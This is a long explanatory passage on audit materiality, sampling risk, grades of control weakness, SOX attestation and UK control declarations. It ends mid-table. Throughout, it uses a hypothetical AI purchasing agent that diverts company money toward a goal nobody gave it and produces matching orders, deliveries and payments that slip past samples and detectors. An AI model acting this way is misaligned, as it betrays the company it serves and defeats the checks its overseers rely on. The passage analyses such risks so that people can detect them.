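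The agent may also have diverted the money to pursue a goal that no one at the company gave it, without anyone manipulating it. The bulletin refers to the intent of *management*, and no manager intended this. The criminal provision applies to a *person* who acts knowingly, a term that on an ordinary reading does not include software. A company could therefore classify the diversion as a system error, although it may have more in common with theft. The staff's leniency makes more sense for scattered mistakes in routine processing than for payments that all benefit the same recipient and that the agent may make again.

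The company's duties to keep accurate books and to control its spending do not depend on anyone's intent. The U.S. Code requires it to have reasonable assurance that payments follow management's "general or specific authorization". An agent with permission to buy office supplies is not authorized to pay for nothing, even if the payment is within the agent's spending limit.

Human intent becomes relevant once a manager learns of the diversion. If she leaves the false entries in the books, the company can no longer call them an unnoticed error. If she knowingly fails to implement the required controls, she may be criminally liable. The auditor may doubt that an illegal act occurred without a human thief, and may consider $40,000 clearly inconsequential. Asking Grundfest's question would give the auditor a stronger reason to tell the audit committee, because the same agent makes another $50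 million of payments every year.

### After someone finds the error

These rules do little to help find a small theft. The PCAOB accepts in AS 2105.03 that auditors ordinarily cannot design tests for errors that matter only because of their nature. A $40,000 diversion would be 16 average-sized payments among the example company's 400,000, and their size would not make them stand out. The SEC staff wrote their bulletin to help people evaluate misstatements that an audit has already identified, not to help auditors decide how much to test. A controller worried about diversions of this size therefore needs other controls to find them.

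Companies often leave errors uncorrected even after the auditor has found them. At the same advisory committee meeting, Preeti Choudhary, one of the researchers who had studied auditors' materiality amounts, described about 2,500 audits of public companies between 2004 and 2015. According to Ho, the auditors found no errors in 18% of them. The company corrected none of the errors in 41%, some in 30%, and all in only 10%. Many of these errors were presumably small and innocent, so the figures do not show widespread abuse. But Choudhary also said that uncorrected errors tend to persist. In less than 1% of the audits, companies left errors above the materiality threshold uncorrected, and 12% of those cases later led to restatements.

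Munter complained that his staff often heard companies reverse the bulletin's reasoning by arguing that qualitative factors made a large error immaterial. Some argued that investors had no interest in a particular line of the accounts, or in past accounts. He replied that the larger an error is, the harder it is for qualitative factors to outweigh its size.

Companies have an incentive to make such arguments. If an error was material to earlier accounts, the company must reissue them in what is called a "Big R" restatement, which can damage its reputation and force executives to return some of their pay. If the error was immaterial to those accounts but would distort the current year's, a quieter "little r" revision is enough. Little r revisions rose from about 35% of restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. Some people attribute this mainly to better controls and audits, and the total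 number of restatements did fall every year from 2013 to 2020. It is impossible to tell from the percentages alone how much of the change comes from biased judgments, but Munter had seen analyses that seemed designed to conclude that an error was immaterial.

Munter's objection has a limit, because materiality legally depends on all the information available to an investor. Circumstances can therefore in principle make a large error less important, as well as a small one more important. Munter did not deny this, but he asked companies to judge from the investor's point of view and to ignore what a restatement would cost them.

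Critics complain that the test is too vague to settle such disputes. When the SEC issued the bulletin, its chief accountant, Lynn Turner, said that it did not break new ground, but Mondaq's *A Broader View Of Materiality* (1999) argued that it contained new interpretations. The law firm Akin Gump wrote in *Coming to Terms with Materiality Judgments for SEC Financial Statements* (2022) that all the attention from the SEC and the courts had not necessarily produced the clarity that markets wanted. The firm found that Munter's statement offered no new insight into how a reasonable investor decides what is material.

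Turner, who was the bulletin's main architect and so is hardly a neutral judge, defended it at the 2024 meeting and blamed most of the problems on poor oversight and enforcement. John White, a former director of the SEC division that reviews company filings, said that none of the many people he had asked had suggested that the list of factors was incomplete or outdated. The critics' complaint does not show that a fixed percentage would work better. If everything below 5% were automatically immaterial, the example company's managers could safely add $7 million to its profit every year. A flexible test removes that certainty but leads to more arguments about individual errors.

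More disclosure decisions may soon depend on this flexible test. In March 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that companies need to disclose only material details of their income taxes, even if other details exceed the numerical thresholds in a 2023 accounting rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Stresses Materiality in Corporate Income Tax Disclosures* (2026). Thomson Reuters reported in July that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, also supports a general exemption that would let companies omit immaterial information from their filings, even where the SEC's main disclosure rules call for it. Neither position would change the duty to keep accurate books, because both concern only what companies must disclose.

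## Audit risk and the chance that a sample catches small diversions

An auditor who has set tolerable misstatement at $6 million must decide how many of the example company's 400,000 payments to examine. Examining all of them by hand would cost too much, so she draws a sample and accepts some risk of missing a large error. She uses a simple model to work out how much risk she can accept and, from that, the sample size. Here she would examine a few hundred payments. That sample will probably include part of a $6 million diversion, but it will very probably miss one of $50,000.

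### The three parts of audit risk

A material misstatement reaches investors only if it occurs, the company's controls miss it and the auditor misses it too. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines a risk for each step:

- *Inherent risk* (IR) is how susceptible an item in the accounts is to a material misstatement, before considering any controls.
- *Control risk* (CR) is the risk that the company's controls will not prevent or detect such a misstatement in time.
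- *Detection risk* (DR) is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will not detect it.

AS 1101 says only that audit risk (AR) depends on these risks. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, offers a formula in its appendix. In simplified form, it is:

AR = IR × CR × DR

Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%. She sets inherent risk at 100%, because she does not want to rely on purchases being naturally free of error, and judges that the controls would miss a $6 million misstatement half the time. Detection risk is then 5% / (100% × 50%) = 10%, so her procedures must have a 90% chance of detecting a misstatement that large.

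The appendix splits detection risk into the risk that broad checks, such as comparing this year's spending with last year's, miss a misstatement and the risk that detailed tests of single payments miss it. If the broad checks would catch half of what the controls miss, the detailed tests can miss 20% rather than 10%. If the controls miss only 10% of misstatements and there are no broad checks, the detailed tests can miss 50%. Strong controls and strong broad checks together can make detailed tests unnecessary. The external auditor of a company with good controls may therefore do fewer detailed tests and have fewer chances to come across a small theft.

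### Objections to the model

In 1983, the accounting researchers Cushing and Loebbecke questioned whether the risks are independent, as multiplying them seems to assume. Companies usually put stronger controls where theft is more likely, so inherent risk and control risk are often related. Cushing and Loebbecke suggested defining inherent risk in light of the quality of the controls.

The auditor's tests can fail for the same reason as the controls. A forged delivery note that deceives the company's clerk may well deceive the auditor. If she misses 40% of the misstatements that get past the controls, rather than 10%, audit risk rises from 5% to 20% (50% × 40%).

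In *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, Leslie (1984) replied that auditors can deal with the first problem by separating controls that prevent errors from those that detect them. The auditor would first judge how likely an error is, given the type of asset and the preventive controls, and then consider the detective controls. For example, a bank that left its securities on office tables would soon lose them, but a maker of two-ton concrete supports would not need armed guards. Leslie therefore rejected the idea that weak controls always mean high inherent risk.

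His reply leaves the problem of the forged delivery note unsolved. The sampling standard solves it on paper by defining the risk that detailed tests fail as the risk that they miss a misstatement the controls and other checks have *already* missed. The risks can then be multiplied even if they are related. But an auditor who takes her 10% from a sampling formula has not considered why the controls failed.

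Leslie had a different objection. The formula gives the chance, before the audit, that a misstatement will occur and escape detection, but someone reading a clean audit report wants to know the chance that the accounts are wrong given that the auditor found nothing. In one of his examples, the chance of a material misstatement is 75%, and 3% of such misstatements would escape every check, so the formula gives an audit risk of 2.25%. The auditor finds nothing if there was no misstatement (25%) or if there was one and it escaped (2.25%), so the risk that remains after a clean result is 2.25 / 27.25, or 8.26%.

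On this reasoning, an auditor who believed that inherent risk was 100% could learn nothing from a clean sample, because she would already be certain that the accounts were wrong. The figure makes more sense as a cautious planning assumption. Suppose she initially thinks a material misstatement is as likely as not. With a control risk of 50% and a detection risk of 10%, the risk left after a clean result is about 5%. If she instead entered her initial 50% in the formula as inherent risk, the formula would allow a detection risk of 20%, and the remaining risk would be 9%.

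All these calculations treat misstatements as accidents. A thief can change his behaviour when he expects an audit, so in 1985 Fellingham and Newman modelled auditing as a game. In their model, the audited company chooses how much effort to put into its controls, and the auditor chooses whether to check that effort before giving her opinion. Each side's best choice depends on what the other does. In some of their numerical examples, the solution requires choosing at random.

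A simpler game shows why this matters for theft. Suppose that checking a delivery costs the company $2,000, always exposes a theft and recovers the money. A thief gains $10,000 if nobody checks and loses $40,000 if somebody does. He steals if the company never checks, but if it always checks, he doesn't steal and the checks waste money. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the company checks 20% of the time and the thief steals 20% of the time. At those rates, the thief breaks even on average, and a check recovers an average of $2,000, which is what it costs. The risk of theft in this game depends on the checks, so an auditor cannot estimate it first and choose her tests afterwards.

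Game theory has not given auditors an easy replacement for the formula. Fellingham and Newman expected game theory to be as hard to apply as earlier methods, because an auditor must know the other side's costs and rewards as well as her own. Later experiments supported their model best in settings where it called for random choices, but it failed to predict a significant part of what participants did.

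The PCAOB says that its formula does not include every factor but that some auditors find it useful for planning. That seems fair for honest errors, though for theft the game suggests that auditors should at least make their selections unpredictable.

### Selecting dollars at random

In *monetary-unit sampling*, the auditor picks dollars at random from the $1 billion of purchases, with every dollar equally likely to be chosen, and examines the payments that contain them. She is therefore ten times as likely to examine a $25,000 payment as one of $2,500. The PCAOB calls this method sampling with probability proportional to size and lists it among the acceptable ways to select at random. She would examine any payment of $6 million or more separately, because a misstatement in that payment alone could reach the tolerable amount.

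If someone has diverted $6 million, 0.6% of the dollars are bad, and the chance that a randomly selected dollar is good is 99.4%. The chance that all *n* selected dollars are good is 0.994 to the power of *n*, or approximately e to the power of −0.006*n*. The auditor wants this to be no more than her detection risk of 10%. Solving for *n* gives:

n = −ln(DR) × population / tolerable misstatement

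For the example company, this is 2.303 × $1 billion / $6 million, or 384 dollars. (Without the approximation, the answer is 383.)

The table shows how likely these 384 selections are to include at least one dollar that the AI agent diverted. In the last column, the sample comes only from the agent's $50 million of payments.

| Amount diverted in a year | 384 dollars from all purchases | 384 dollars from the agent's purchases |
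|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 90% | almost 100% |
| $500,000 | 17% | 98% |
| $50,000 | 2% | 32% |

The external auditor has little reason to concentrate on the agent in this way. Its payments are 5% of all purchases, so only about 19 of her 384 sampled dollars would come from them. A controller or internal auditor who worries about the agent in particular has a much better chance of catching a diversion if they draw a sample of the same size from the agent's payments alone.

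A small diversion is still expensive to find. The company would need to make about 46,000 selections from all purchases to have a 90% chance of selecting part of a $50,000 diversion. At the hypothetical $15 per payment used earlier for a second review, this would cost about $690,000. Sampling only the agent's payments would take about 2,300 selections and cost about $35,000, which is less than the loss but still a lot to spend when there may be no diversion.

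Dividing the $50,000 into more payments does not change the chance of selection, since the number of diverted dollars stays the same. Repeating the diversion each year raises that chance. If the agent diverts $500,000 a year and the auditor draws a new sample each year, she has a 62% chance of selecting at least one diverted dollar over five years. If the agent diverts $50,000 a year, the chance is only 17% over ten years.

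The sample of 384 is just large enough if every selected payment is good. Suppose one of the sampled dollars belongs to a $2,500 payment for goods that never arrived. The PCAOB requires the auditor to project errors in a sample to the population, and one bad dollar in 384 projects to $2.6 million of bad purchases, well below $6 million. But if the true figure were $6 million, a sample of this size would contain at most one bad dollar about a third of the time. That is much more than the 10% risk she was willing to accept, so she would probably have to do more testing. If the error turns out to be fraud, the PCAOB also expects her to consider its wider implications.

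### Testing controls payment by payment

When auditors test a control, they usually count payments rather than dollars. For example, an auditor may check whether a second employee approved each payment in her sample. The PCAOB calls each failure to follow the control a deviation, and it calls the highest rate of deviations the auditor can accept the tolerable rate.

In one of the PCAOB's examples, the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor finds no deviations in 60 items. She may conclude that the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% is acceptably low. If the rate were exactly 5%, the chance of finding no deviations in 60 items would be 4.6%. If she finds two or more deviations, she may decide that the risk is too high. If she can tolerate a rate of 10% because she also has evidence from other tests, 25 items without a deviation leave a risk of only 7%.

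A 5% rate would mean 20,000 deviations among the example company's payments, which is also the number of payments the AI agent makes in a year. A deviation is not necessarily a bad payment, since a payment without a recorded approval may still be correct. But a test that can tolerate thousands of deviations is not designed to find a few hundred bad payments.

Suppose 0.1% of all payments are diversions, which is 400 payments worth $1 million at the average size. A random sample of 25 payments has a 2.5% chance (1 − 0.999²⁵) of including at least one diversion. A sample of 60 has a 5.8% chance, and the auditor would need to sample about 2,995 payments to reach 95%.

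Even if she selects one of these payments, she may find no deviation, because a manager may have approved it without asking whether the goods arrived. The required approval would then be there, and the control would seem to have worked.

### Recognising a bad payment

Every percentage so far is the chance of *selecting* a bad payment, which the auditor must then recognise. The PCAOB distinguishes sampling risk, the risk that the sample is unrepresentative, from nonsampling risk, which covers other reasons for missing a misstatement. Under paragraph .11 of its sampling standard, in the wording that applies until 15 December 2026, an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a material misstatement because she uses the wrong procedure or fails to recognise an error in the documents.

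An auditor may fail to recognise a diverted payment in her sample if its order, invoice and delivery record agree with one another. If she has a 50% chance of recognising each such payment, independently of the others, her chance of detecting a $6 million diversion falls from 90% to 68%. Her chance falls from 17% to 9% for a $500,000 diversion, and from 2% to 1% for a $50,000 diversion. Doubling the sample to 768 would restore the original chances.

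However, if the same person or system produced all the false documents, the auditor will probably see through all of them or none. If her procedure has a 50% chance of working on these documents, her chance of detecting the $6 million is 45%. A larger sample cannot raise that chance above 50%, so she would do better to look for a different kind of evidence.

The PCAOB's formula assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible, which according to the standard can be achieved through good planning and supervision. That assumption may be reasonable for an invoice with the wrong total, but it is much less convincing for forged documents, since auditors rarely check whether documents are authentic. SEC staff also warned in a 2022 statement on fraud that auditors who focus on the risk of error may overlook the risk of fraud.

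If missing documents prevent an auditor from testing a payment in a control sample, she should ordinarily count it as a deviation. A fraudulent payment with a complete file may pass the same test, so a legitimate payment with a lost invoice may draw more scrutiny.

The most useful evidence comes from someone who had no part in making the payment, such as the manager whose department was supposed to receive the goods. This matters especially for the AI agent. If it places the order, records the delivery and makes the payment, the three records agree because they have the same source.

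### Testing every payment

Software can now compare all 400,000 payments with their orders and invoices, which removes sampling risk. The PCAOB calls this technology-assisted analysis and changed two of its standards to cover it. The changes apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for a company that uses the calendar year, the 2026 audit is the first under the new rules.

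The rules do not require auditors to use such software. According to the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), an investor group wanted the Board to consider requiring some types of it, but the Board said this was outside the project's scope. Auditors who use it in detailed tests must determine whether the payments they identify for investigation indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls.

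A test of every transaction can flag dozens or even hundreds of items. PCAOB inspectors found that some auditors did not properly evaluate flagged items. The PCAOB does not say how auditors should investigate these items, but auditors may sometimes deal with similar ones as a group. For example, if hundreds of customer payments differ from their invoices only because exchange rates moved, and the contracts allow for this, the auditor may not need to investigate each one.

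Several commenters asked whether a test of the whole population that flags nothing is sufficient evidence, but the PCAOB declined to give a general answer. An auditor who has matched every quantity invoiced with the quantity shipped may still need to examine evidence from outside the company, such as customers' purchase orders, because false records can also match.

The new rules also require auditors to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company has received from outsiders and passed on to the auditors, because the company could have changed it. In its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025), the Center for Audit Quality asked the PCAOB to postpone this requirement because it was not clear enough to implement. The PCAOB has since issued a policy statement on implementing it.

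Matching only finds payments that break a rule someone has written. Auditors also have to test journal entries, the individual records in a company's ledger. These tests rely mainly on known patterns and rules, according to *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (2026). The paper tries combining them with machine learning, which might find suspicious patterns that nobody has thought to look for.

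An anomaly detector would ideally learn from a ledger in which someone had marked every bad entry. Labelling entries on that scale is practically infeasible, according to *Anomaly Detection in Double-entry Bookkeeping Data by Federated Learning System* (2025), so many detectors instead learn what ordinary entries look like and flag those that differ. One method trains a neural network to compress each entry and then reconstruct it. Because the network trains mostly on common kinds of entry, it reconstructs unusual ones badly, and a poor reconstruction is a reason to flag an entry.

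The lack of labels also makes it hard to evaluate a detector, because nobody knows how many bad entries it missed. Researchers often insert artificial anomalies to get around this. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) describes a public test ledger with eight anomaly markings, six of which its creators placed among entries that the usual audit rules already select. A detector could score well on those six and still miss a bad payment that no rule selects. *AuditCopilot* (2025) tests language models on a large real ledger as well as an artificial one. Real ledgers provide a more realistic test, but they show how much fraud a detector misses only if someone has independently established which entries are fraudulent.

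Detectors that flag unusual entries may also miss an unnecessary $2,500 purchase of office supplies by the AI agent, because it may look much like the company's other purchases. If the agent has made such purchases since its first day, the detector's baseline for normal spending also includes them. The controller would then need to compare them with data from outside the agent's own records, such as what similar departments buy.

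### False alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when bad payments are rare. Suppose 200 of the example company's 400,000 payments are bad, for a total loss of $500,000. A detector flags 90% of the bad payments and 1% of the good ones. These rates are invented, and 90% is probably too high for bad payments that look ordinary.

| | Payments | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 200 | 180 |
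| Good | 399,800 | 3,998 |
| Total | 400,000 | 4,178 |

Only 180 of the 4,178 flagged payments, about 4%, are bad. A reviewer would see more than twenty good payments for each bad one and might start approving them without much thought. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of good payments, 31% of its flags would be correct, but a stricter detector will usually miss more of the bad ones.

The detector is still useful. A random sample of 4,178 payments would contain about two bad ones on average, compared with 180 among the flagged payments. Reviewing all the flagged payments at $15 each would cost about $63,000 and could expose $450,000 of bad payments.

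If there are only 20 bad payments, worth $50,000, the detector would still flag about 4,000 good ones, and the company would spend about $60,000 to find $45,000. With these rates and costs, the review pays for itself only if the annual loss exceeds about $67,000, assuming the reviewer recognises every bad payment she sees. If she recognises half, the loss would have to exceed about $135,000.

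## Grades of control weakness and what companies disclose

An auditor who learns that nobody checks the AI agent's payments has found a control weakness, even if every payment she examined was correct. She must judge how serious it is, because that determines who must be told. US rules sort such weaknesses into three grades, and companies normally have to disclose only those in the most serious grade. The grade depends on how wrong the accounts could be, which is different from how much money the company could lose.

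### The three grades

The definitions come from AS 2201, the PCAOB standard on audits of internal control. A *deficiency* exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow managers or employees, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time. The design is deficient if a necessary control is missing or would fail even if everyone followed it. At the example company, this would be the case if nobody had the job of confirming that the goods the agent ordered arrived. The operation is deficient if a sound control fails in practice, for example, if a manager has that job but confirms every delivery without checking.

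A *material weakness* is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will not prevent, or detect in time, a material misstatement in the annual or quarterly accounts. A "reasonable possibility" can be less than probable, and the auditor does not have to put a percentage on it.

A *significant deficiency* is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to merit the attention of the people who oversee financial reporting. The definition sets no dollar amount, so two auditors could agree that a gap could never cause an $8 million misstatement, the example company's materiality threshold, and still disagree about whether it merits the audit committee's attention.

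### Grading what could go wrong

Severity depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a misstatement and on how large that misstatement could be, not on whether one has occurred. A company can therefore have a material weakness even when its accounts are entirely correct. The PCAOB warns that an auditor who finds no misstatements cannot conclude from this that a control works, and has to test the control itself.

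To judge the possible size of a misstatement, the auditor considers the amounts exposed to the deficiency and the volume of transactions, this year and in future years. An account generally can't be overstated by more than its recorded amount, but it could be understated by more. Small misstatements are often more likely than large ones. To judge the likelihood, she considers factors such as how easily someone could steal the asset and how much judgment the figure requires. She must also consider deficiencies together if they affect the same account, because several minor ones can add up to a material weakness.

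Other controls may make up for the gap. The PCAOB calls these *compensating controls* and counts them only if they are precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. Suppose the example company's controller compares the agent's spending with its budget every month and investigates any excess above $500,000. She could miss at most $6 million of excess spending a year, which is below the $8 million threshold. If she investigated only above $1 million, she could miss up to $12 million, and the comparison would be too imprecise to count. Even the stricter version depends on a good budget, because if the budget has $5 million of slack, the agent could misdirect that much without exceeding it.

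Four events are in themselves signs of a material weakness: fraud by senior management, "whether or not material"; a restatement to correct a material misstatement; a material misstatement that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed; and ineffective oversight by the audit committee. The $40,000 family holiday that the chief financial officer charged to the company is 0.5% of the materiality threshold, but he supervises the people who are supposed to stop such payments, so the auditor has reason to doubt controls far beyond travel expenses. Theft by a clerk, even of $400,000, is not one of the four signs. When a sign is present, the auditor still has to evaluate the underlying deficiency.

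The PCAOB also uses the Securities Exchange Act's standard of a prudent official. The auditor should treat a deficiency as a sign of a material weakness if it might stop such an official from concluding with reasonable assurance that the company records transactions well enough to prepare its financial statements. This is only part of the statutory test, and it does not cover whether the official would be satisfied that every payment had a proper purpose.

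### The same agent with two limits

Suppose first that the agent spends $50 million a year and orders goods, records their delivery and pays for them without a second check. The amount exposed is more than six times the $8 million materiality threshold, but the grade depends on whether the auditor finds a reasonable possibility of a misstatement above that threshold. She might reason that the agent could record $10 million of undelivered goods as inventory. Assets and profit would then each be overstated by $10 million, and the agent's own delivery records would support the false figure.

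The company might reply that employees count the inventory every December and would notice the missing goods. A thorough count may be a good compensating control for the annual accounts, but it would come too late for the first three quarterly reports. Unless the company has some other check during the year, the auditor would have a strong case for a material weakness, even if the agent has never made an error.

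Now suppose the company caps the agent's total spending at $2 million a year and changes nothing else. The agent can then overstate the accounts by no more than about $2 million a year, a quarter of the threshold. On its own, the missing check would probably not be a material weakness. It might be a significant deficiency, or only a deficiency, and in either case the company might never have to tell its investors about it.

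That conclusion holds only if someone other than the agent enforces the cap, the auditor has evidence that the cap works, and it covers the whole exposure. If the company runs five such agents that all lack the same check and record purchases in the same account, the possible misstatement is $10 million. Even with a single agent, false inventory could build up to the threshold over four years.

In both cases, the auditor grades possible misstatements, and a loss that the company correctly records as an expense may not cause one. If the agent with the $50 million limit spent $10 million on supplies that the company did not need, an auditor might argue that the loss was large enough that investors needed a separate disclosure, and that omitting it was a misstatement. It would be much harder to make that argument about the $2 million agent. A company that loses $1.5 million a year through such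 an agent could truthfully report that its internal control over financial reporting is effective.

### Who learns of each grade

The table shows what the PCAOB requires the auditor to do when she finds each kind of gap in an audit of internal control.

| Grade | Whom she informs in writing | Her published report |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | Management (the audit committee learns that she has done so) | Does not mention it |
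| Significant deficiency | Management and the audit committee | Does not mention it |
| Material weakness | Management and the audit committee | Identifies it and gives an adverse opinion on the controls |

One material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion. If management left the weakness out of its assessment, the auditor must say so in her report and describe the weakness and its actual and potential effects. Investors can then see that management and the auditor disagreed.

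Investors can conclude much less from a clean opinion. The auditor plans her work to find material weaknesses and does not have to search for anything less severe. The PCAOB forbids her to issue a report stating that she noted no lesser deficiencies, because readers might take this as assurance that none exist. The audit committee should be equally careful, because it learns of the significant deficiencies the auditor happened to find, and these may not include the missing check on a $2 million agent.

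Management must also give the auditor a letter disclosing all the deficiencies found in its evaluation. The letter must describe even immaterial fraud if it involves senior managers or employees with a significant role in the controls. An AI agent that records deliveries and pays suppliers may well have a significant role, but it is not an employee. Management could therefore read the wording as excluding money that the agent diverted on its own, though it would still have to disclose the missing control if it knew about it.

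The opinion on the controls applies to a single date, the end of the company's financial year. A company that discovers a material weakness in March and repairs it by September may be able to report effective controls in December, if the repaired control has worked long enough to give the auditor evidence. This gives companies a good reason to fix weaknesses quickly, but the yearly figures therefore understate how many companies had a material weakness at some point.

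### How many companies report a material weakness

Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year and publish the result. Section 404(b) requires the external auditor to attest to that assessment, but many companies are exempt. The exemption depends mainly on *public float*, the market value of the shares held by people outside the company's control group.

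"Large accelerated filers", with a float of at least $700 million, need the attestation. "Accelerated filers", with a float of at least $75 million, generally need it too. "Non-accelerated filers" are exempt. These are companies with a float below $75 million, or with annual revenue below $100 million and a float below $700 million. "Emerging growth companies" are also exempt. A company can keep that status for up to five years after it first sells shares to the public.

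The following figures come from the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to change these categories. The percentages in the second row are averages over recent years. The estimates in the third row are those percentages multiplied by the number of companies in 2024.

| | Large accelerated | Accelerated | Non-accelerated |
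|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in 2024 | 2,115 | 757 | 3,104 |
| Management reports ineffective controls | about 5% | about 16% | about 42% |
| Estimated number per year | 106 | 121 | 1,304 |
| Ineffective four years in a row, to 2024 | about 0.4% | about 4% | about 25% |

Roughly 1,500 of almost 6,000 companies therefore report at least one material weakness in a typical year, and about 85% of those 1,500 don't need an auditor's attestation. Where auditors do attest, they and management report ineffective controls at nearly identical rates, so auditors probably issue about 200 adverse opinions each year.

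The near-identical rates are poor evidence that managers would find the same weaknesses without an auditor. An auditor who finds a material weakness tells management before either publishes a report, so the two usually agree by then.

Companies do not always correct the weaknesses they disclose. More than two-thirds of the non-accelerated filers that reported ineffective controls in 2024 had done so for at least four years running. Many of these companies are small, and hiring another accountant may cost more than they think the correction is worth.

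### Weaknesses that companies do not disclose

Nobody can count undisclosed weaknesses directly, so researchers look at what happens when an auditor starts or stops testing the controls. In 2011, the SEC's staff reviewed the evidence on accelerated filers and concluded that auditor testing had generally led to the disclosure of control deficiencies that management had not previously disclosed. This suggests that managers working alone miss some weaknesses or grade them too leniently. However, most of the research came from the first years of Section 404, when companies had little practice assessing their controls. Auditors now have to consider a company's controls even when they give no opinion on them, so a formal opinion may add less than it used to.

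In 2020, the SEC exempted smaller companies with annual revenue below $100 million from the attestation requirement, and the share of them that obtained an attestation fell sharply. A study cited by the SEC compared the exempted companies with those that still needed an attestation and found no significant difference in the material weaknesses that managers disclosed or in the quality of financial reporting.

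This is evidence against a large effect, but the number of disclosed weaknesses could stay the same if controls deteriorate without an auditor's attention while managers also miss more of the weaknesses. The result for reporting quality is more informative than the result for disclosures. But reporting quality may take years to change, because an auditor had recently tested the newly exempt companies' controls. The SEC expects the effects of an exemption to be gradual.

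Restatement rates are also hard to interpret. Non-accelerated filers make "Big R" restatements, those for material errors, only slightly more often than accelerated filers. Missing attestations may allow more serious errors than this small difference suggests, because the exempt group includes many companies with little or no revenue, which rarely have to restate. Emerging growth companies restate more often than the others, but they are also younger, so their higher rate may have little to do with the exemption.

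All of this research concerns weaknesses that could lead to a material misstatement. It provides little evidence about a gap like the one around the $2 million agent, which a company could find, grade correctly and lawfully decide not to disclose.

### The proposal to exempt more companies

In May 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish the middle category and raise the threshold for large accelerated filers from $700 million to $2 billion. A company would also have to file reports for five years before it could become a large accelerated filer. Every other company would be exempt from the auditor's attestation. The exempt companies would make up about 81% of reporting companies and about 6.5% of public float.

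More than half of all reporting companies are already exempt from the attestation requirement. The SEC estimates that the proposal would exempt another 1,596, or about 60% of those that now need an attestation. Management would still have to assess the controls, and auditors would still have to tell the audit committee about any significant deficiency or material weakness they found while auditing the accounts.

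With the same agent and the same missing check, the example company could fall on either side of the new threshold, depending on how investors value it. At a tax rate of 21%, its profit after tax is about $126 million. If outsiders hold all the shares and investors value the company at 15 times that profit, its float is $1.9 billion and it would be exempt from attestation. At 20 times, its float is $2.5 billion and it would still need an attestation.

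Supporters of the new exemptions want to save companies money. In 2019, the SEC estimated that an attestation costs a company a total of $210,000 a year. The Government Accountability Office later examined 98 companies that had lost their exemption and found that their audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000, though probably only part of the increase was due to the attestation. For the example company, that would be 0.14% of pre-tax profit. At $210,000 each, 1,596 exemptions would save about $335 million a year. The actual savings may be higher, because the newly exempt companies would be larger than those behind these estimates.

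Some comments on the proposal also cited research finding that earlier exemptions led to no detectable decline in reporting quality and were associated with more investment and more sales of new shares. According to a summary of the comments published by Mondaq, the researchers cautioned against extending their findings. They studied companies with low revenue, and many of the companies the SEC now wants to exempt are much bigger.

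George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, favours simpler categories but opposes this version. In his comment letter, Georgiev (2026) pointed out that the five-year rule would exempt companies of any size. GE Vernova, which separated from General Electric, has a public float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. It already obtains an attestation, but would no longer need one until it had reported for five years as a separate company. He also doubted that Congress had authorised the SEC to exempt most public companies by changing a definition.

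Georgiev rejected the 6.5% figure as a measure of the harm. He argued that it would be the right measure if the rules protected investors only as owners of the whole market, but the existing rules apply to each company separately. His objection seems sound for someone with most of her savings in one exempt company, though the SEC's figure is more reassuring for someone with a broad index fund.

Exempt companies could still choose to obtain an attestation, but fewer than 6% did so in 2024. The SEC takes this as a sign that most of them think the cost exceeds the benefit, but acknowledges that companies may ignore benefits to the wider market. Relying on choice is also a problem because managers who suspect that their controls are weak have the least reason to invite an auditor to publish an opinion on them.

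The SEC had not adopted the proposal by 23 November 2026, when A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) still described it as a proposed rule. The law firm expected some of the SEC's pending rules to be final in early 2027. Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework* says this one is likely to be final in the first half of 2027 at the earliest. In the meantime, the $75 million and $700 million thresholds remain in force.

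### The British declaration

The United Kingdom is asking for more disclosure, though with less auditing than Section 404(b) requires. Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which applies to financial years starting from January 2026, the board of a listed company must declare in the annual report whether its material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. If any were not, the board must describe the problem and what it has done or plans to do about it.

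The declaration covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones. A control that stops the agent from buying $10 million of useless supplies could therefore count, even if the accounts record every purchase correctly. The code does not define a material control, and each board draws up its own list. According to Mondaq, guidance from the Financial Reporting Council, the British audit regulator, suggests controls over fraud, critical IT risks, important external reports and threats to the company's solvency or business model. On those grounds, a board might well include controls over the $50 million agent but could reasonably leave out those over the $2 million one.

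The external auditor gives no opinion on the declaration. She reads it and considers whether it is materially inconsistent with the accounts or with what she learned during the audit. Even if she has found a significant deficiency in the same area, she need not automatically conclude that the board is wrong. Revised standards from June 2026 also require her to explain in her report how the company's internal controls affected her audit, which may give investors some indication of problems the board did not mention.

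Boards may have a legal reason to avoid declaring their fraud controls ineffective. Since 2025, a large British company can be criminally liable if an employee or agent commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. Such a declaration makes that defence harder to prove. The offence does not cover thefts *from* the company, but the same controls may guard against both, so a board worried about prosecution may also say less about its exposure to theft.

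## Loss rates that businesses accept

None of these disclosure rules requires a company to eliminate theft and error, and few companies try. They spend money on prevention as long as it saves more than it costs. An *accepted loss* is one that an organisation expects and leaves in place because preventing it would cost more. Card issuers and shops accept such losses at rates ranging from a few cents to more than a dollar per $100.

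### When prevention stops paying

Suppose the example company loses $1 million a year to wrongful payments if it does nothing to prevent them. The table shows what happens as it spends more on prevention. The figures are invented, but they follow the usual pattern, in which the first measures are the most effective.

| Spent on prevention | Remaining loss | Total cost | Saved by the last $100,000 |
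|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | |
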